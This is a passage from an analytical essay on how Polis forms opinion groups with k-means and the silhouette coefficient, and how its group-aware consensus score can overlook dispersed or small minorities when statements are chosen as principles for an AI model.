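This example uses only the six pet owners' positions on the first axis. Ana is at 1.83, Carla at 1.5, Ben at 0.7, Eva at −1.0, Femi at −1.1 and Dev at −2.0. Suppose K is 2 and the starting points are Ana's and Ben's positions. Carla is nearer to Ana, and the three cat people (Eva, Femi and Dev) are nearer to Ben, so he starts in their group. The centres move to 1.67 and −0.85. Ben is now nearer to Ana and Carla's centre, so he joins them, and the centres move to 1.34 and −1.37. After that, nobody changes group.

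The aim is to minimise the sum of squared distances between people and the centres of their groups. Each round reduces that sum, but the process can stop at a worse result than a different start would have given. According to teaching notes from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, a widely used software library therefore runs k-means from several starts and keeps the best result.

### The silhouette coefficient

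More groups always allow a smaller sum of squared distances, so that sum cannot be used to choose K. The silhouette coefficient instead compares each person's distance from their own group with their distance from the next nearest group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the person's average distance from the other members of their group, and b is their average distance from the members of the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the person clearly belongs in their group, a score near 0 means they are on the boundary between two groups, and a negative score means they are closer to another group. Someone alone in a group scores 0 by convention. The score for the whole map is the average of everyone's scores.

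With three groups, k-means would separate Ben from Ana and Carla. The table gives the scores for two and three groups, using only the first axis.

| | Two groups | Three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Carla | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Ben | 0.53 | 0 |
| Eva | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Femi | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Dev | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The two-group split scores much higher. Ben's score falls to 0 when he is alone in his group. Carla's score also falls, even though she is still grouped with Ana, because her nearest other group is now Ben's instead of the cat people.

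### What Polis does

Polis runs k-means twice. As Small and colleagues describe it, the first run divides the participants into 100 fine clusters, mainly to reduce the data the software sends when it redraws the map. In a conversation with 1,000 people, a fine cluster contains ten on average. The second run sorts the fine clusters into K groups, for each K from 2 to 5, and the software calculates a silhouette coefficient for each result.

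Polis adopts a new value of K only after that value has had the highest coefficient four times in a row. It waits because a few votes early in a conversation can change which value is highest, and groups that appeared and vanished would confuse anyone watching the map. If K = 3 starts to have the highest coefficient only at the very end of a conversation, the software may never report the third group.

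Small conversations have a lower limit on the number of groups. Gelauff found the rule in the source code:

maximum K = min(5, 2 + floor(n/12))

where n is the number of points to be grouped and "floor" means rounding down. The six pet owners could form only two groups, whatever they thought. The limit reaches five once there are 36 points, so it was five in all of Gelauff's conversations. Polis applies the same rule when it looks for subgroups inside each group. These could reveal a minority within a larger bloc, but group-aware consensus uses only the main groups.

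### Why k-means prefers groups of similar size

Suppose that 1,000 participants form two blocs of 475 and a minority of 50 that sits near one of the blocs. K-means has already placed a centre in each bloc. When K increases to 3, the third centre can either go to the minority or split one of the blocs in half.

Assume that each bloc is round and follows a bell curve, and measure distance in standard deviations. If k-means cuts a bloc through the middle, the average position of each half is √(2/π), or about 0.8, from the old centre. The cut therefore reduces the sum of squared distances by

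475 × 2/π ≈ 302

Separating m people from a bloc of n, when the two averages are a distance d apart, reduces the sum by

n × m / (n + m) × d²

With n = 475 and m = 50, separating the minority saves 45.2 × d², which exceeds 302 only if d is more than about 2.6. With a minority of ten, the saving is 9.8 × d², so d has to be about 5.6. A smaller minority has to be farther from the bloc for separating it to save as much as splitting the bloc of 475 people, who broadly agree.

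This is a heuristic, since it considers only two places for the third centre and real groups are neither perfectly round nor perfectly separate. It is also too favourable to the minority, because k-means draws its boundary halfway between two centres regardless of how many people are on each side. If the minority is 2.6 standard deviations away, the boundary initially puts about 46 members of the bloc on the minority's side. They pull the minority's centre towards the bloc, which moves the boundary and puts more of the bloc on the minority's side. Repeating the calculation until the boundary stops moving gives the following results for the minority of 50, assuming that the other bloc is too far away to affect them.

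| Minority's distance from its bloc | Size of the group k-means forms around it | Share of that group from the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 standard deviations | 194 | 25% |
| 3 | 164 | 30% |
| 4 | 75 | 67% |
| 5 | 54 | 93% |

At 2.6 or 3 standard deviations, Polis might report a third group that contains nearly every member of the minority but consists mostly of people from the bloc. A convener who read the group's typical statements would mostly learn what one side of the bloc thinks. For ten people at 5.6 standard deviations, k-means may keep them as a separate group or gradually add much of the bloc to it, depending on where the algorithm starts.

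The EPFL notes give an example of the same weakness, in which k-means merges a small, dense cluster into a large one beside it.

Polis' own code appears to weight each fine cluster by the number of people in it, which makes the second run roughly equivalent to grouping the people themselves. Red Dwarf, a separate Python version of the Polis calculations, has a tool that imitates the fine clusters but passes on only their centres, without their sizes, according to the code in Polis Community's *API Reference*.

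Leaving out the sizes of the fine clusters helps small groups. When k-means spreads many centres over a two-dimensional map, the density of centres is roughly proportional to the square root of the density of people. A well-separated minority of 50 alongside two groups of 475 would get about 14 of the 100 fine clusters (√50 divided by √50 + 2√475), with only 5% of the people. If every fine cluster counts equally, the minority has nearly three times its normal influence on where the final centres go.

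### Why the silhouette can reject a group that k-means has found

Polis can fail to report a minority that k-means would isolate cleanly. For example, a conversation might have two blocs of 475 people whose centres are 10 standard deviations apart, and a minority of 50 centred 5 standard deviations from one of them, at right angles to the line between the blocs. With K = 3, k-means separates the minority almost perfectly. But if everyone is treated as being at the average distance from each group, the silhouette coefficient is about 0.80 for two groups and 0.74 for three, so Polis would report two.

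When the minority becomes its own group, its members' scores rise from about 0.57 to 0.66. But the scores of the 475 people in the neighbouring bloc fall from about 0.79 to 0.66, because their nearest other group is now 5 standard deviations away instead of 10. That bloc is nearly ten times as large as the minority, so its loss outweighs the minority's gain.

In this example, the minority would have to be about 7 standard deviations from its neighbours before the software chose three groups. If the blocs were only 5 standard deviations apart, about 4.5 would be enough. The more sharply a conversation divides into two camps, the more distinct a minority must be for the software to report it as a separate group.

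### How many people clustering needs

Calculations that assume perfect bell curves ignore random variation between samples. In *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022) tested how often common clustering methods detect real subgroups. They generated artificial datasets with known subgroups, varied the number, size and separation of those subgroups, and applied k-means and several alternatives, with and without first reducing the number of dimensions.

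Dalmaijer and colleagues found that about 20 people per subgroup were enough to detect the subgroups if their centres were about four standard deviations apart. Adding people beyond that did not help much, but greater separation did. Many small differences could add up to a large enough separation. They recommend 20 to 30 people per expected subgroup, and advise against clustering unless the subgroups are likely to be far apart.

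A 5% minority in a sample of 1,000 has 50 members, which is enough for detection by size alone. A 1% minority has ten, and the sample would have to be 2,000 to 3,000 people to include 20 to 30 of them. Separation is the greater obstacle. In the worked example of the opinion map, even a 5% minority that differed strongly on 150 of the 275 statements was only about three standard deviations away.

Fuzzy clustering did better than k-means when subgroups were about three standard deviations apart. It gives each person a degree of membership in every group instead of assigning them to one. A participant who has cast 34 votes could reasonably be described as 60% in a large bloc and 40% in a minority.

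### How many groups Polis has reported

Polis nearly always reports two or three groups. Gelauff compared the reported numbers with a recount based on the final votes. The recount allowed the same range of two to five groups but did not use the earlier states of the calculation.

| | Two groups | Three groups | Four groups | Five groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | 85 (74.6%) | 20 (17.5%) | 6 (5.3%) | 3 (2.6%) |
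| Recounted from the final votes (112 conversations) | 70 (62.5%) | 15 (13.4%) | 15 (13.4%) | 12 (10.7%) |

The two counts agreed in 70 of the 112 conversations that had both. The recount gave more groups in 33 and fewer in nine.

The same final votes could produce different groups if they had arrived in a different order, because Polis starts each update from the axes, group centres and tally of consecutive wins left by the previous one. This makes updates quick and keeps the picture on participants' screens steady. Chance in the starting position matters much less. When Gelauff repeated the calculation with six random starts in each of 180 conversations, 97.8% of the results were identical.

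Nobody can fully check a reported grouping afterwards, because the exported data contain only the final state. Gelauff tried to recover the reported groups from the exports but could not do so "in any meaningful way".

Gelauff explicitly does not claim that Polis reports too few groups and that the recount is right. The recount removes the dependence on the past, but it has the same weaknesses as the live calculation where both rely on the two-dimensional map, filled-in votes and silhouette coefficient. An additional group might be a minority that the live calculation missed, but it might equally be half of a bloc, or people who agreed with everything. Finding out would require looking at how its members voted and, ideally, checking whether the group still appears when some participants or statements are left out.

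The large number of increases suggests that the live calculation is slow to add groups. This may be because most conversations begin with few participants and a simple grouping, and each later update starts from that grouping. The explanation is hard to confirm without the intermediate states.

### Why two groups may mean none

Polis cannot choose fewer than two groups. The silhouette coefficient compares a person's own group with the nearest other group, so it cannot be calculated when there is only one. If 1,000 people formed a single round cloud on the map, the software would still divide them, and the dividing line would run through the most crowded part.

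nishio (2024), in *Polis-like visualization of the 2022 House of Councillors election*, came across this when applying a similar method to Japanese politicians' answers to a survey by the University of Tokyo and the newspaper Asahi Shimbun. The method produced two groups, but there was no gap between them. nishio concluded that the proper interpretation was either that there was only one cluster or that the algorithm had forced the data into two.

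Colouring the politicians by party showed that members of the Communist Party and Reiwa, a small left-wing party, were close together on the map, although the method had not reported either party as a group. When nishio kept only two distinct parties of equal size, 30 Communists and 30 members of the governing Liberal Democratic Party, the method separated them neatly, but it could not find small parties when everyone else was included.

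The 2023 exercise on AI principles also produced two groups. By itself, this is not evidence that Americans are divided into two camps over how a chatbot should behave, since the software would have reported at least two groups in any case. The size of the difference between the groups' votes is better evidence, but it needs careful interpretation because k-means forms groups that differ. Even a single cloud of points, cut in half, will have somewhat different averages on each side.

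A convener could compare the silhouette coefficient for the real votes with the coefficients for shuffled votes, which contain no real groups. If the coefficient for the real votes is no higher, reporting a single group would be more honest. In the recount, 12 conversations had the maximum of five groups, and some might have had more without that limit, although Gelauff says the minimum of two is the only limit that ever affects the result.

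Gelauff notes that facilitators, journalists and researchers tend to start with the number of groups when they describe a conversation, as if that number were a finding about the public.

### Other ways to find groups

Red Dwarf uses the same steps as Polis by default, but its users can change the limits on K, keep more than two dimensions, or replace the projection and the clustering method. Two other platforms, Agora and the Finnish service Voxit, now use it to compute their opinion groups. Raising the limit on K would not help much to detect a small minority if the software still chose K by the silhouette coefficient, since that score can be higher for two groups even when a third is obvious.

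Density-based methods identify groups as crowded areas separated by emptier ones. The best known, DBSCAN, starts with a person who has at least a set number of neighbours within a set distance, adds those neighbours, and keeps expanding the group until the surrounding area is no longer crowded. Anyone left outside a group is labelled as noise. Of the four methods that EPFL compares, only DBSCAN can label points as noise and determine the number of clusters itself. It is therefore less likely to attach a small, tight minority to a large bloc just because that bloc is nearest.

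Density-based clustering still needs a gap between groups to separate them. If 50 people sit beside a bloc of 475 with the same spread, the density between them does not dip until they are about 3.5 standard deviations apart. Polis also pulls people with few votes towards the middle of the map, which tends to fill gaps. The minimum number of neighbours is hard to set, because a minimum of 15 rules out a minority of ten, while a minimum of three produces clusters from random scatter. On EPFL's data with no structure, all four methods, including DBSCAN, returned clusters. Participants labelled as noise belong to no group, so the consensus score would need a separate rule for them.

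Network clustering doesn't use a map. It links participants who vote alike and looks for sets of people with many links among themselves and few to others. This could find a minority whose axis ranks too low to appear on the map. But, as with UMAP, many of the links would be accidental, because any two people have voted on so few of the same statements. The most common approach, which maximises a score called modularity, also tends to merge small communities when the network is large. An adjustable setting can make it find smaller ones, but somebody has to choose that setting.

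Grossi points to fair clustering, a family of methods that add a requirement about how the algorithm treats people. "Fair" has several meanings, and not all of them help a minority get noticed. Some versions require each cluster to contain a balanced mix of known demographic groups, which would by design spread a minority across the opinion groups.

A proportional version is closer to what a minority needs. With N people and K centres, it requires that no group of N/K people would all be closer to some other centre than to any of the K chosen. But for 1,000 people and five centres, N/K is 200, so the guarantee doesn't cover a group of 50. Protecting a 5% minority would take 20 centres, and protecting a 1% minority would take 100, which is the number of fine clusters Polis has.

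Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, make nearly the opposite complaint about k-means, that it often creates uneven groups or excludes outliers. This is compatible with its tendency to produce groups of similar size, since a few people who are far enough away can still have a centre of their own. Yang and Bachmann wanted groups for face-to-face discussion, so they cut the opinion map into pizza-like slices with about the same number of people in each.

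A committee of residents distributing arts funding in the Swiss city of Winterthur first talked in six groups of six or seven people with similar preferences, so that niche interests would get a hearing. They then talked in mixed groups. It doesn't matter much for that purpose whether each group is a real opinion group, but it matters a great deal for detecting minorities. Dividing 1,000 people into six equal groups would put any minority of 50 into groups of about 167.

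### The case for a few simple groups

The Computational Democracy Project defends its choice mainly by arguing that people can understand it. People can think about "a handful of opinion groups" and the statements typical of each, but not about thousands of participants and statements at once. The project accepts that there is no single right way to detect groups. It is studying newer methods, but is reluctant to add them to the live software without weighing the trade-offs, and it wants to develop a framework for weighing them.

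This argument works well for the map participants see during a conversation. A map with 20 groups, several of them accidental, would be hard to read, and people might reasonably distrust it. K-means is also fast and easy to explain.

The need for a simple picture is a weaker argument for having few groups when the groups determine which statements become principles for an AI model. Participants need that simplicity while they vote, but the convener has time for a slower analysis after voting closes. Gelauff recommends that conveners do this analysis, with cleaned data and a stated purpose. Conveners could keep the two or three main groups for the public report and search separately for smaller ones, using more dimensions, several clustering methods and shuffled votes for comparison.

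The analyst would have to account for votes in the exported file on statements that Polis leaves out of the grouping, such as rejected ones. The database stores agreement as −1 and disagreement as +1, while the export uses the opposite signs. Someone who combined the two without noticing this could mistake a minority's objections for support.

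## Minorities that agree on one point and differ on the rest

Better clustering can help detect a minority only if its members vote alike on many statements. Members of a dispersed minority share a position on only one or a few statements, so a method that compares whole voting records has no basis for grouping them.

Members of a small cluster, by contrast, vote more like one another than like other people across the whole list. An outlier is a single participant whose votes resemble nobody else's. Random disagreement is harder to tell apart from a dispersed minority, because people misread statements or press the wrong button, and 80 accidental disagreements look the same in the vote matrix as 80 deliberate ones.

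A second statement on the same subject can help distinguish a firmly held minority view from accidental votes. If 8% of 1,000 people reject each of two similar statements by accident, only about six will reject both (0.08 × 0.08 × 1,000). If 80 people firmly hold the view, nearly all 80 will reject both. But when each person casts 34 votes on 275 statements, only about 15 of the 1,000 participants will vote on both, including about one of the 80. To use this test, the convener would have to show both statements to everybody.

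Gelauff found that participants spent 10.1% longer on a statement when they voted against the majority than when they voted with it, which is some evidence that dissent is not mostly careless clicking. The difference came from brief hesitations, so it can't show whether any particular vote was deliberate.

### Eighty people who reject one statement

Suppose 1,000 people in two equal blocs all vote on 21 statements. The blocs vote opposite ways on ten statements about the main dispute. On ten unrelated statements, everyone agrees or disagrees at random, with equal probability. On the last statement, 8% of the participants disagree, half of them in each bloc.

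| | People | Main dispute (10 statements) | Unrelated matters (10 statements) | Last statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A, most members | 460 | Agree | Random | Agree |
| Bloc A, dissenters | 40 | Agree | Random | Disagree |
| Bloc B, most members | 460 | Disagree | Random | Agree |
| Bloc B, dissenters | 40 | Disagree | Random | Disagree |

Opposite votes on a statement differ by 2, so each disagreement adds 4 to the squared distance between two people. Two members of the same bloc disagree on about five of the unrelated statements, so their squared distance is about 20, or about 24 if only one of them rejects the last statement. The squared distance between two dissenters from opposite blocs is about 60. A dissenter is therefore much closer to the people in their own bloc who accept the last statement than to the dissenters in the other bloc.

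The opinion map does not show even the small difference. The last statement has a variance of 0.29, compared with 1 for each unrelated statement and 10 for the axis of the main dispute. It also has no correlation with the main dispute, because the dissenters are spread evenly across both sides. PCA therefore gives it almost no weight on either axis. K-means finds the same two groups of 500 whether the 80 people agree or disagree with the last statement.

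Using more axes would not bring the dissenters together, because the distances above already include all 21 statements. Each additional statement in their shared position would add 4 to their distance from the rest of their bloc. Dissenters from opposite blocs would be closer to each other than to the rest of their own bloc only if that position covered more than ten statements, the number in the main dispute. With ten or fewer, they could at most appear as two small clumps, one beside each bloc.

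### What a larger sample changes

None of these distances depends on the number of participants. With 10,000 people there would be 800 dissenters, 400 in each bloc, but there would still be two groups.

More participants make it clearer how many people reject the statement. In the 2023 exercise on AI principles, each statement had at most 139 votes on average, so dissent of 8% would mean about 11 disagreements, and the true figure could plausibly be between 3.5% and 12.5%. With ten times as many participants and the same list of statements, there would be about 111 disagreements, and the range would narrow to between 6.6% and 9.4%. A convener could then be fairly sure how common the dissent was and compare its frequency in the two groups.

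### The Uber conversation in Taiwan

The strongest opponents of regulation in the 2015 Taiwanese conversation about Uber were probably a real dispersed minority. They tended to be either firmly for Uber or firmly against it. According to Small and colleagues, the map's second axis seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation and was largely independent of attitudes to Uber. This axis accounted for 6.2% of the variance, compared with 22% for the first. Most participants supported regulation, so there was less disagreement for it to capture.

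Unlike the 80 dissenters in the invented table, these opponents of regulation differed from others on an issue that had its own axis, so someone studying the map could notice them. They still did not become an opinion group, because the dispute over Uber spread people out much more.

The evidence for this minority is thin, since Small and colleagues judged the pattern by eye and do not say how many people it involved. Polis draws people with few votes towards the centre of the map. People who are far from the centre on one axis will therefore often be far from it on the other, because they voted more. This could explain part of the pattern, although it should affect the strongest supporters of regulation too.

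In *Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng examined the same conversation day by day, using groups that a Polis data scientist had recomputed. There were four groups on the first official day of voting, three on the second and two on the third. Judging by participants' numbers, only a few hundred of the nearly 2,000 had joined by then. The extra groups may have appeared by chance because the sample was small, and there is no sign that any of them consisted of opponents of regulation.

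Moats and Tseng also drew a network linking participants to the statements they agreed with. It showed a fuzzy boundary between the two groups. Many people in the "anti-Uber" group liked Uber's prices or its flexible work, and many in the "pro-Uber" group wanted the company to insure passengers and follow local rules. Moats and Tseng acknowledge that the network may understate the division because it leaves out disagreements. For the same reason, it is poorly suited to finding a minority whose members have in common only the statements they reject.

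Moats and Tseng suspect that showing participants two distinct groups may have hardened the division. The split into two groups came slightly before the statements became more plainly for or against Uber. However, the convener had opened with a yes-or-no question, whether Uber should follow the same laws as taxi companies, which could also have hardened the division.

Audrey Tang, who later became Taiwan's digital minister, says that ideas reached the government's agenda if they got more than 85% approval across groups. An 8% minority spread evenly over both groups could not have blocked an idea, since approval could still have reached 92% in each. Tang recalls that "nobody disagreed" with the resulting proposals, which included insurance rules and a duty to serve rural areas, though some of the strong opponents of regulation presumably did.

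### Three thought experiments

The following cases are invented. In each, 8% of participants reject a proposed principle for an AI model, and those who reject it come from all parts of the political spectrum.

Some religious believers, both conservative and progressive, oppose the principle that the AI should play any character a user requests, because they object to a chatbot speaking as God or a prophet. An exception would affect other users little, but the votes alone do not show what exception the objectors want. If the objectors also shared views on medicine, sex and education, they would begin to resemble a small cluster.

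Blind participants would reject a principle that the AI should answer with charts and pictures whenever it can, because their screen readers cannot read the images aloud. They share this practical need but may agree on nothing else. Most sighted people would probably support adding text descriptions if somebody proposed it, just as participants in the 2023 exercise supported accessibility for people with disabilities. But because hardly anyone would disagree with the proposal, a search for dissent would not identify the people who need it most.

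Suppose participants vote on the principle that the AI should remember past conversations so that it can give better help. Some disagree because they live with an abusive partner who checks their devices, and a stored conversation could reveal that they had asked how to leave. Others disagree because they dislike companies keeping their data. The count of disagreements combines people the feature would annoy with people it could put in danger. Those in the most danger may pass or not take part at all.

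### Whether one shared position is enough

One reason not to let these minorities block statements is that losing votes is a normal part of democracy. Ackerman (1985), in *Beyond Carolene Products*, calls this the "principle of minority acquiescence". A minority must be free to take part, but it has to accept current decisions even when it feels strongly and believes the majority is wrong. Dispersed minorities are also very common. If 8% of people rejected each of 275 statements, the average person would belong to 22 such minorities. If each minority could block the statement it rejected, none of the statements would pass.

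A footnote in a 1938 US Supreme Court decision suggested that courts should take special care to protect "discrete and insular minorities". Ackerman argues that this is the wrong test of political weakness. Once racial and religious minorities can vote and organise freely, the groups with the greatest claim to protection will increasingly be others, such as poor people and victims of sexual discrimination. Protecting only opinion groups has a similar flaw, because people have to stand apart on the map to count as a group. The blind participants and the people at risk of abuse may be scattered across the map and unaware of one another.

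Ackerman was writing about courts overruling legislatures, a much stronger remedy than these minorities would need from a convener. They could have a claim to be heard without having a veto. The convener would find out why they object and consider an exception before adopting the principle. The strength of that claim should depend mainly on how much the principle would burden them and how much an exception would burden everyone else. By that standard, the people at risk of abuse have the strongest case of the three groups, even if they are a small part of the 8%.

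Polis votes don't show what participants stand to lose. In 2021, Small and colleagues planned to let participants mark a statement as important to them. Moats and Tseng support that idea and suggest going further by grouping people according to what is at stake for them instead of what they think.

### Dissent on single statements

The simplest way to look for a dispersed minority is to ignore the groups and count the disagreements on each statement, but 8% dissent is easy to overlook. In Gelauff's data, disagreements make up 17.0% of votes on participants' statements and 29.4% of votes on conveners' opening statements. On the polarisation index that Huang and colleagues used, a split of 92% to 8% scores 0.16, below the median of 0.25 for statements in their exercise.

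A convener who sorts statements by dissent will mostly find disputes between large blocs. Checking who rejects the popular statements that are about to become principles would be more useful. Selection rules that don't require clusters can help people who support a rare statement, but a convener can't learn from them why someone rejects a common one.

### Statements about the voter's own situation

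Statements about the participants themselves, such as "I am retired", can help too. The Computational Democracy Project's *Metadata* explains that Polis excludes these statements from the clustering if the convener marks them as metadata, because demographic information can divide people strongly without reflecting their opinions.

Tang says that the Uber conversation began with simple statements, such as having taken an Uber or being a taxi driver. Two statements about experience, on having used Uber abroad and having paid its higher peak prices, were among those that best distinguished the pro-Uber group. They presumably helped separate Uber's customers from everyone else, whatever each person thought about regulation.

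However, such statements are valuable for finding minorities whose members are scattered over the map, such as users of screen readers. In the Uber conversation, the moderator wrote "I am a Taxi driver" and "I am a Uber driver", but Moats and Tseng's list of statements marks both as moderated out. Later participants would not have seen them, which made it harder to check whether drivers in either group shared a concern.

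Someone has to think of the right question in advance, and participants have to answer it honestly. An 8% minority would also cast only about 11 votes on an average statement, too few for a reliable estimate.

### Demographic breakdowns and false findings

If the recruiter has recorded age, gender or income, the convener can compare groups without asking participants more questions. This works only for the categories the recruiter tracks, which in the 2023 exercise did not include race. The comparison might reveal the religious objection if the data include religion, but it would not reveal people at risk of abuse if they were equally common in every category.

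Making many comparisons will also produce false findings. Comparing ten demographic groups on 275 statements takes 2,750 tests. Even if there were no real differences, about 138 tests would appear significant if each had a 5% chance of a false alarm. The strictest common correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. An 8% subgroup with 11 votes on an evenly split statement would then have to differ from everyone else by about 67 percentage points to appear significant, so the correction would also hide most real differences.

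A better approach is to use the first results to identify differences that might be real. The convener could then test only five of them on new participants, with enough votes on each statement to detect a difference of realistic size.

### Privacy

Asking more personal questions makes participants easier to identify. The Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix* shows every vote in a conversation from Bowling Green, Kentucky, with one row per participant. The rows have no names, but ten yes-or-no statements about people's circumstances allow 1,024 combinations of answers, so many participants in a sample of 1,000 could have a unique combination. Polis exports also include the time of each vote. An abusive partner who knew when someone took part and a few of their answers might be able to find their other answers.

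If the convener publishes only totals and leaves out small groups, outside researchers can't use the full data to check whether the analysis missed a minority.

### Written reasons

People's reasons can distinguish someone who finds stored conversations annoying from someone endangered by them. Polis does not ask for reasons, and The Computational Democracy Project's *Polis Opinion Matrix* notes that the clustering involves no language processing.

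In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) objects that Polis finds agreement in voting patterns regardless of what the statements mean. The leader of a Dutch civic association told Connor that the "consensus" statements from the association's one experiment were not connected in substance. This is only one convener's experience, but it resembles the problem here, where 80 people can cast the same vote for unrelated reasons.

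Discussion after the vote is one way to collect reasons. In December 2024, vTaiwan held a roundtable on AI regulation that combined Polis with workshops. The method used there picks out divisive statements from the opinion map and tracks how views change in discussion, but a statement with 8% dissent would probably not count as divisive. Yang and Bachmann also warn that group discussion tends to settle on middle-ground solutions that neglect niche interests.

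The convener could instead ask for a short reason whenever someone disagrees. If 17% of the 38,252 votes in the 2023 exercise had been disagreements, this would have produced about 6,500 reasons, or six or seven per participant. A small team could read them all, but having to write them might make some participants stop early or choose "pass". Asking only about statements close to becoming principles would reduce the burden.

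People who write easily would still have an advantage, and someone whose partner reads their messages may be afraid to explain an objection. Staff at a domestic violence shelter could raise the objection for them, so that no one at risk has to identify themselves.

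## How group-aware consensus treats large, small and undetected groups

A minority's influence on the choice of principles can depend largely on whether Polis has reported it as an opinion group. This is because of the formula for group-aware consensus, the score that the team behind the 2023 exercise used to rank the statements.

### The formula

For each group, Polis counts the members who agreed with the statement and adds 1, then divides by the number who voted on it plus 2. It multiplies the results for all the groups:

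score = (A₁ + 1)/(N₁ + 2) × (A₂ + 1)/(N₂ + 2) × ...

A₁ and N₁ are the numbers of agreements and votes in one group, A₂ and N₂ are the same counts for another group, and so on. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which uses a different name for the same score, explains that the extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in a group has voted, and prevent division by zero. This adjustment, called smoothing, has little effect when a group has cast many votes. If 90 of 100 voters agree, the estimate is 0.89 instead of 0.90, but if 9 of 10 agree, it is 0.83.

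The number of votes includes passes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. If 80% of each of two groups agree, 15% pass and 5% disagree, the score is 0.64. That is below the 2023 cut-off of 0.723, which the team had set only to match the length of Anthropic's own constitution. If the formula ignored passes, the score would be 0.89. A principle about screen readers could therefore fail because most people know nothing about them and pass, even if hardly anybody disagrees.

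It isn't entirely clear whether the 2023 exercise used smoothing. Huang and colleagues refer to the original Polis paper's definition, which includes smoothing, but the equation they print doesn't show how they estimated each group's agreement. They also say that a score of 0 means nobody in at least one group agrees and a score of 1 means everybody does. Smoothing makes both scores impossible. However, their highest score was 0.96, and without smoothing, any statement with only a few votes, all of them agreements, would have scored 1. Smoothing therefore seems somewhat more likely, and the team's published code should settle this.

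Smoothing makes little difference for the two large groups in that exercise. An average statement had at most 139 votes, about 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. With smoothing, each group needs about 86% agreement to reach the cut-off, rather than the 85% needed without it.

In the blog post that preceded the paper, Huang and colleagues say they kept the statements that passed a threshold of consensus within both groups. But the threshold applies to the product of the two groups' agreement rates, not to each rate separately. A statement with 98% agreement in one group and 74% in the other scores 0.725 before smoothing and is included, although 26% of the second group did not agree with it.

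### What the claim of protection assumes

Small and colleagues say that the score helps to protect against the tyranny of the majority. CIP's *Community Models*, which describes later work by the Collective Intelligence Project, makes the stronger claim that it "prevents the tyranny of the majority", because a statement will fail if one group strongly dissents from it. For any particular minority, this conclusion depends on three premises:

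1. Polis reports the minority as an opinion group.
2. Enough of its members vote on each statement to show how many of them agree.
3. Blocking statements is the protection that the minority needs.

The Computational Democracy Project says it designed the score so that "even a single small group united in opposition" can keep a statement from scoring highly. But it warns that scores can vary significantly with the groups the software finds. The software can easily miss a minority if its disagreements are too small to appear on the opinion map, or if two groups fit the map better than three.

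### The same 50 people, detected and undetected

Suppose 1,000 people vote on a proposed principle. In each of two blocs of 475 people, 90% agree with it, and in a minority of 50, 30% agree, so overall agreement is 87%. The table gives the score for each way Polis might group them. It leaves out smoothing, which has little effect with this many votes.

| Where Polis puts the 50 people | Shares agreeing | Score |
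|---|---|---|
| In a group of their own | 90%, 90%, 30% | 0.24 |
| Half in each bloc | 87%, 87% | 0.76 |
| All in one bloc | 84%, 90% | 0.76 |

The votes are the same in every row. If Polis detects the minority, the statement's score falls far below 0.723. If it doesn't, the statement becomes a principle that 70% of the minority did not agree with.

If the minority is split between the blocs, it can't stop this statement even by rejecting it unanimously, since the score would still be 0.73. If it forms its own group, it could bring the score down to zero. The score would be 0.729 if 45 of the group's 50 members agreed and 0.713 if 44 did, so six people out of 1,000 could keep the statement below the cut-off by disagreeing or passing.

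The minority gains this power because the formula multiplies one share per group and has no term for the group's size. One person is 2% of a group of 50 but about 0.2% of a group of 475. A member of the detected minority can therefore move their group's share 9.5 times as far as a member of either bloc can.

An undetected minority can still affect whether a statement close to the cut-off is included. If the blocs agreed at 87% instead of 90%, the minority's votes would lower the score from 0.76 to 0.71, enough to exclude the statement. The effect also depends on which group the minority is placed in. The 2023 exercise had one group of roughly 650 people and another of roughly 350. Suppose a minority of 50 all reject a statement, and 90% of the other people in each group agree with it. The statement is included with a score of 0.75 if all 50 are in the larger group, but excluded with a score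 of 0.69 if they are all in the smaller one. A convener could not tell from either score that 50 people had voted together.

Even a detected minority does not have a complete veto, because strong support elsewhere can make up for weak support in one group. The Computational Democracy Project says that the score is more likely to favour a statement with 70% to 80% support in every group than one that only a couple of large groups want. That is true when the remaining group is firmly opposed. A statement with 75% support in each of three groups scores 0.42, while one with 95% support in two groups and 30% in the third scores 0.27. But if the third group is evenly split, the statement the two large groups want scores higher, at 0.45.

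### What happens when there are more groups

The score multiplies together the share of each group that agrees. Every share is below 1, so each additional group lowers the score. If 88% of every group agrees with a statement, the score is 0.77 with two groups, 0.68 with three and 0.53 with five. To score 0.723, a statement needs about 85% agreement in each of two groups, 90% in each of three, or 94% in each of five.

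With a fixed cut-off, the number of groups could therefore determine whether a statement becomes a principle, even if the groups hardly differ in their views. Gelauff's recount showed that the same votes can produce different numbers of groups. Applying the 2023 exercise's cut-off of 0.723 to a conversation with three groups would set a stricter standard, probably unintentionally.

The 2023 team avoided this problem by selecting a fixed number of ideas instead of setting a cut-off score in advance. A third group would have lowered the cut-off along with the scores. The statement that scored 0.24 would almost certainly still have failed, because most statements would have ranked above it, so the six dissenters might have made no difference.

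An extra group can also change how statements rank. Suppose one statement has 70% support in bloc A and 95% in bloc B, and another has 95% in bloc A and 70% in bloc B. With two groups, they tie at 0.67. If k-means splits bloc A into two halves with the same views, bloc A's opinion counts twice, so the first statement falls to 0.47 and the second only to 0.63. The score is meant to restrain majorities, but k-means is more likely to split a large bloc than a small minority, which can give the majority more weight.

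### Small groups and small numbers of votes

When a group has cast few votes, smoothing lowers its estimated support even if every vote is an agreement.

| Votes cast by the group, all agreeing | Estimated share agreeing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.98 |

With 139 votes on an average statement, a 5% minority casts about seven, and two equal blocs cast about 66 each. Suppose a statement really has 95% support in all three groups. If every participant voted on it, it would score about 0.86, above the cut-off of 0.723. With only seven minority votes and 95% agreement in each bloc, it scores 0.78 if all seven agree and 0.68 if six do. There is a 30% chance (1 − 0.95^7) that at least one of the seven will not agree, in which case the statement fails.

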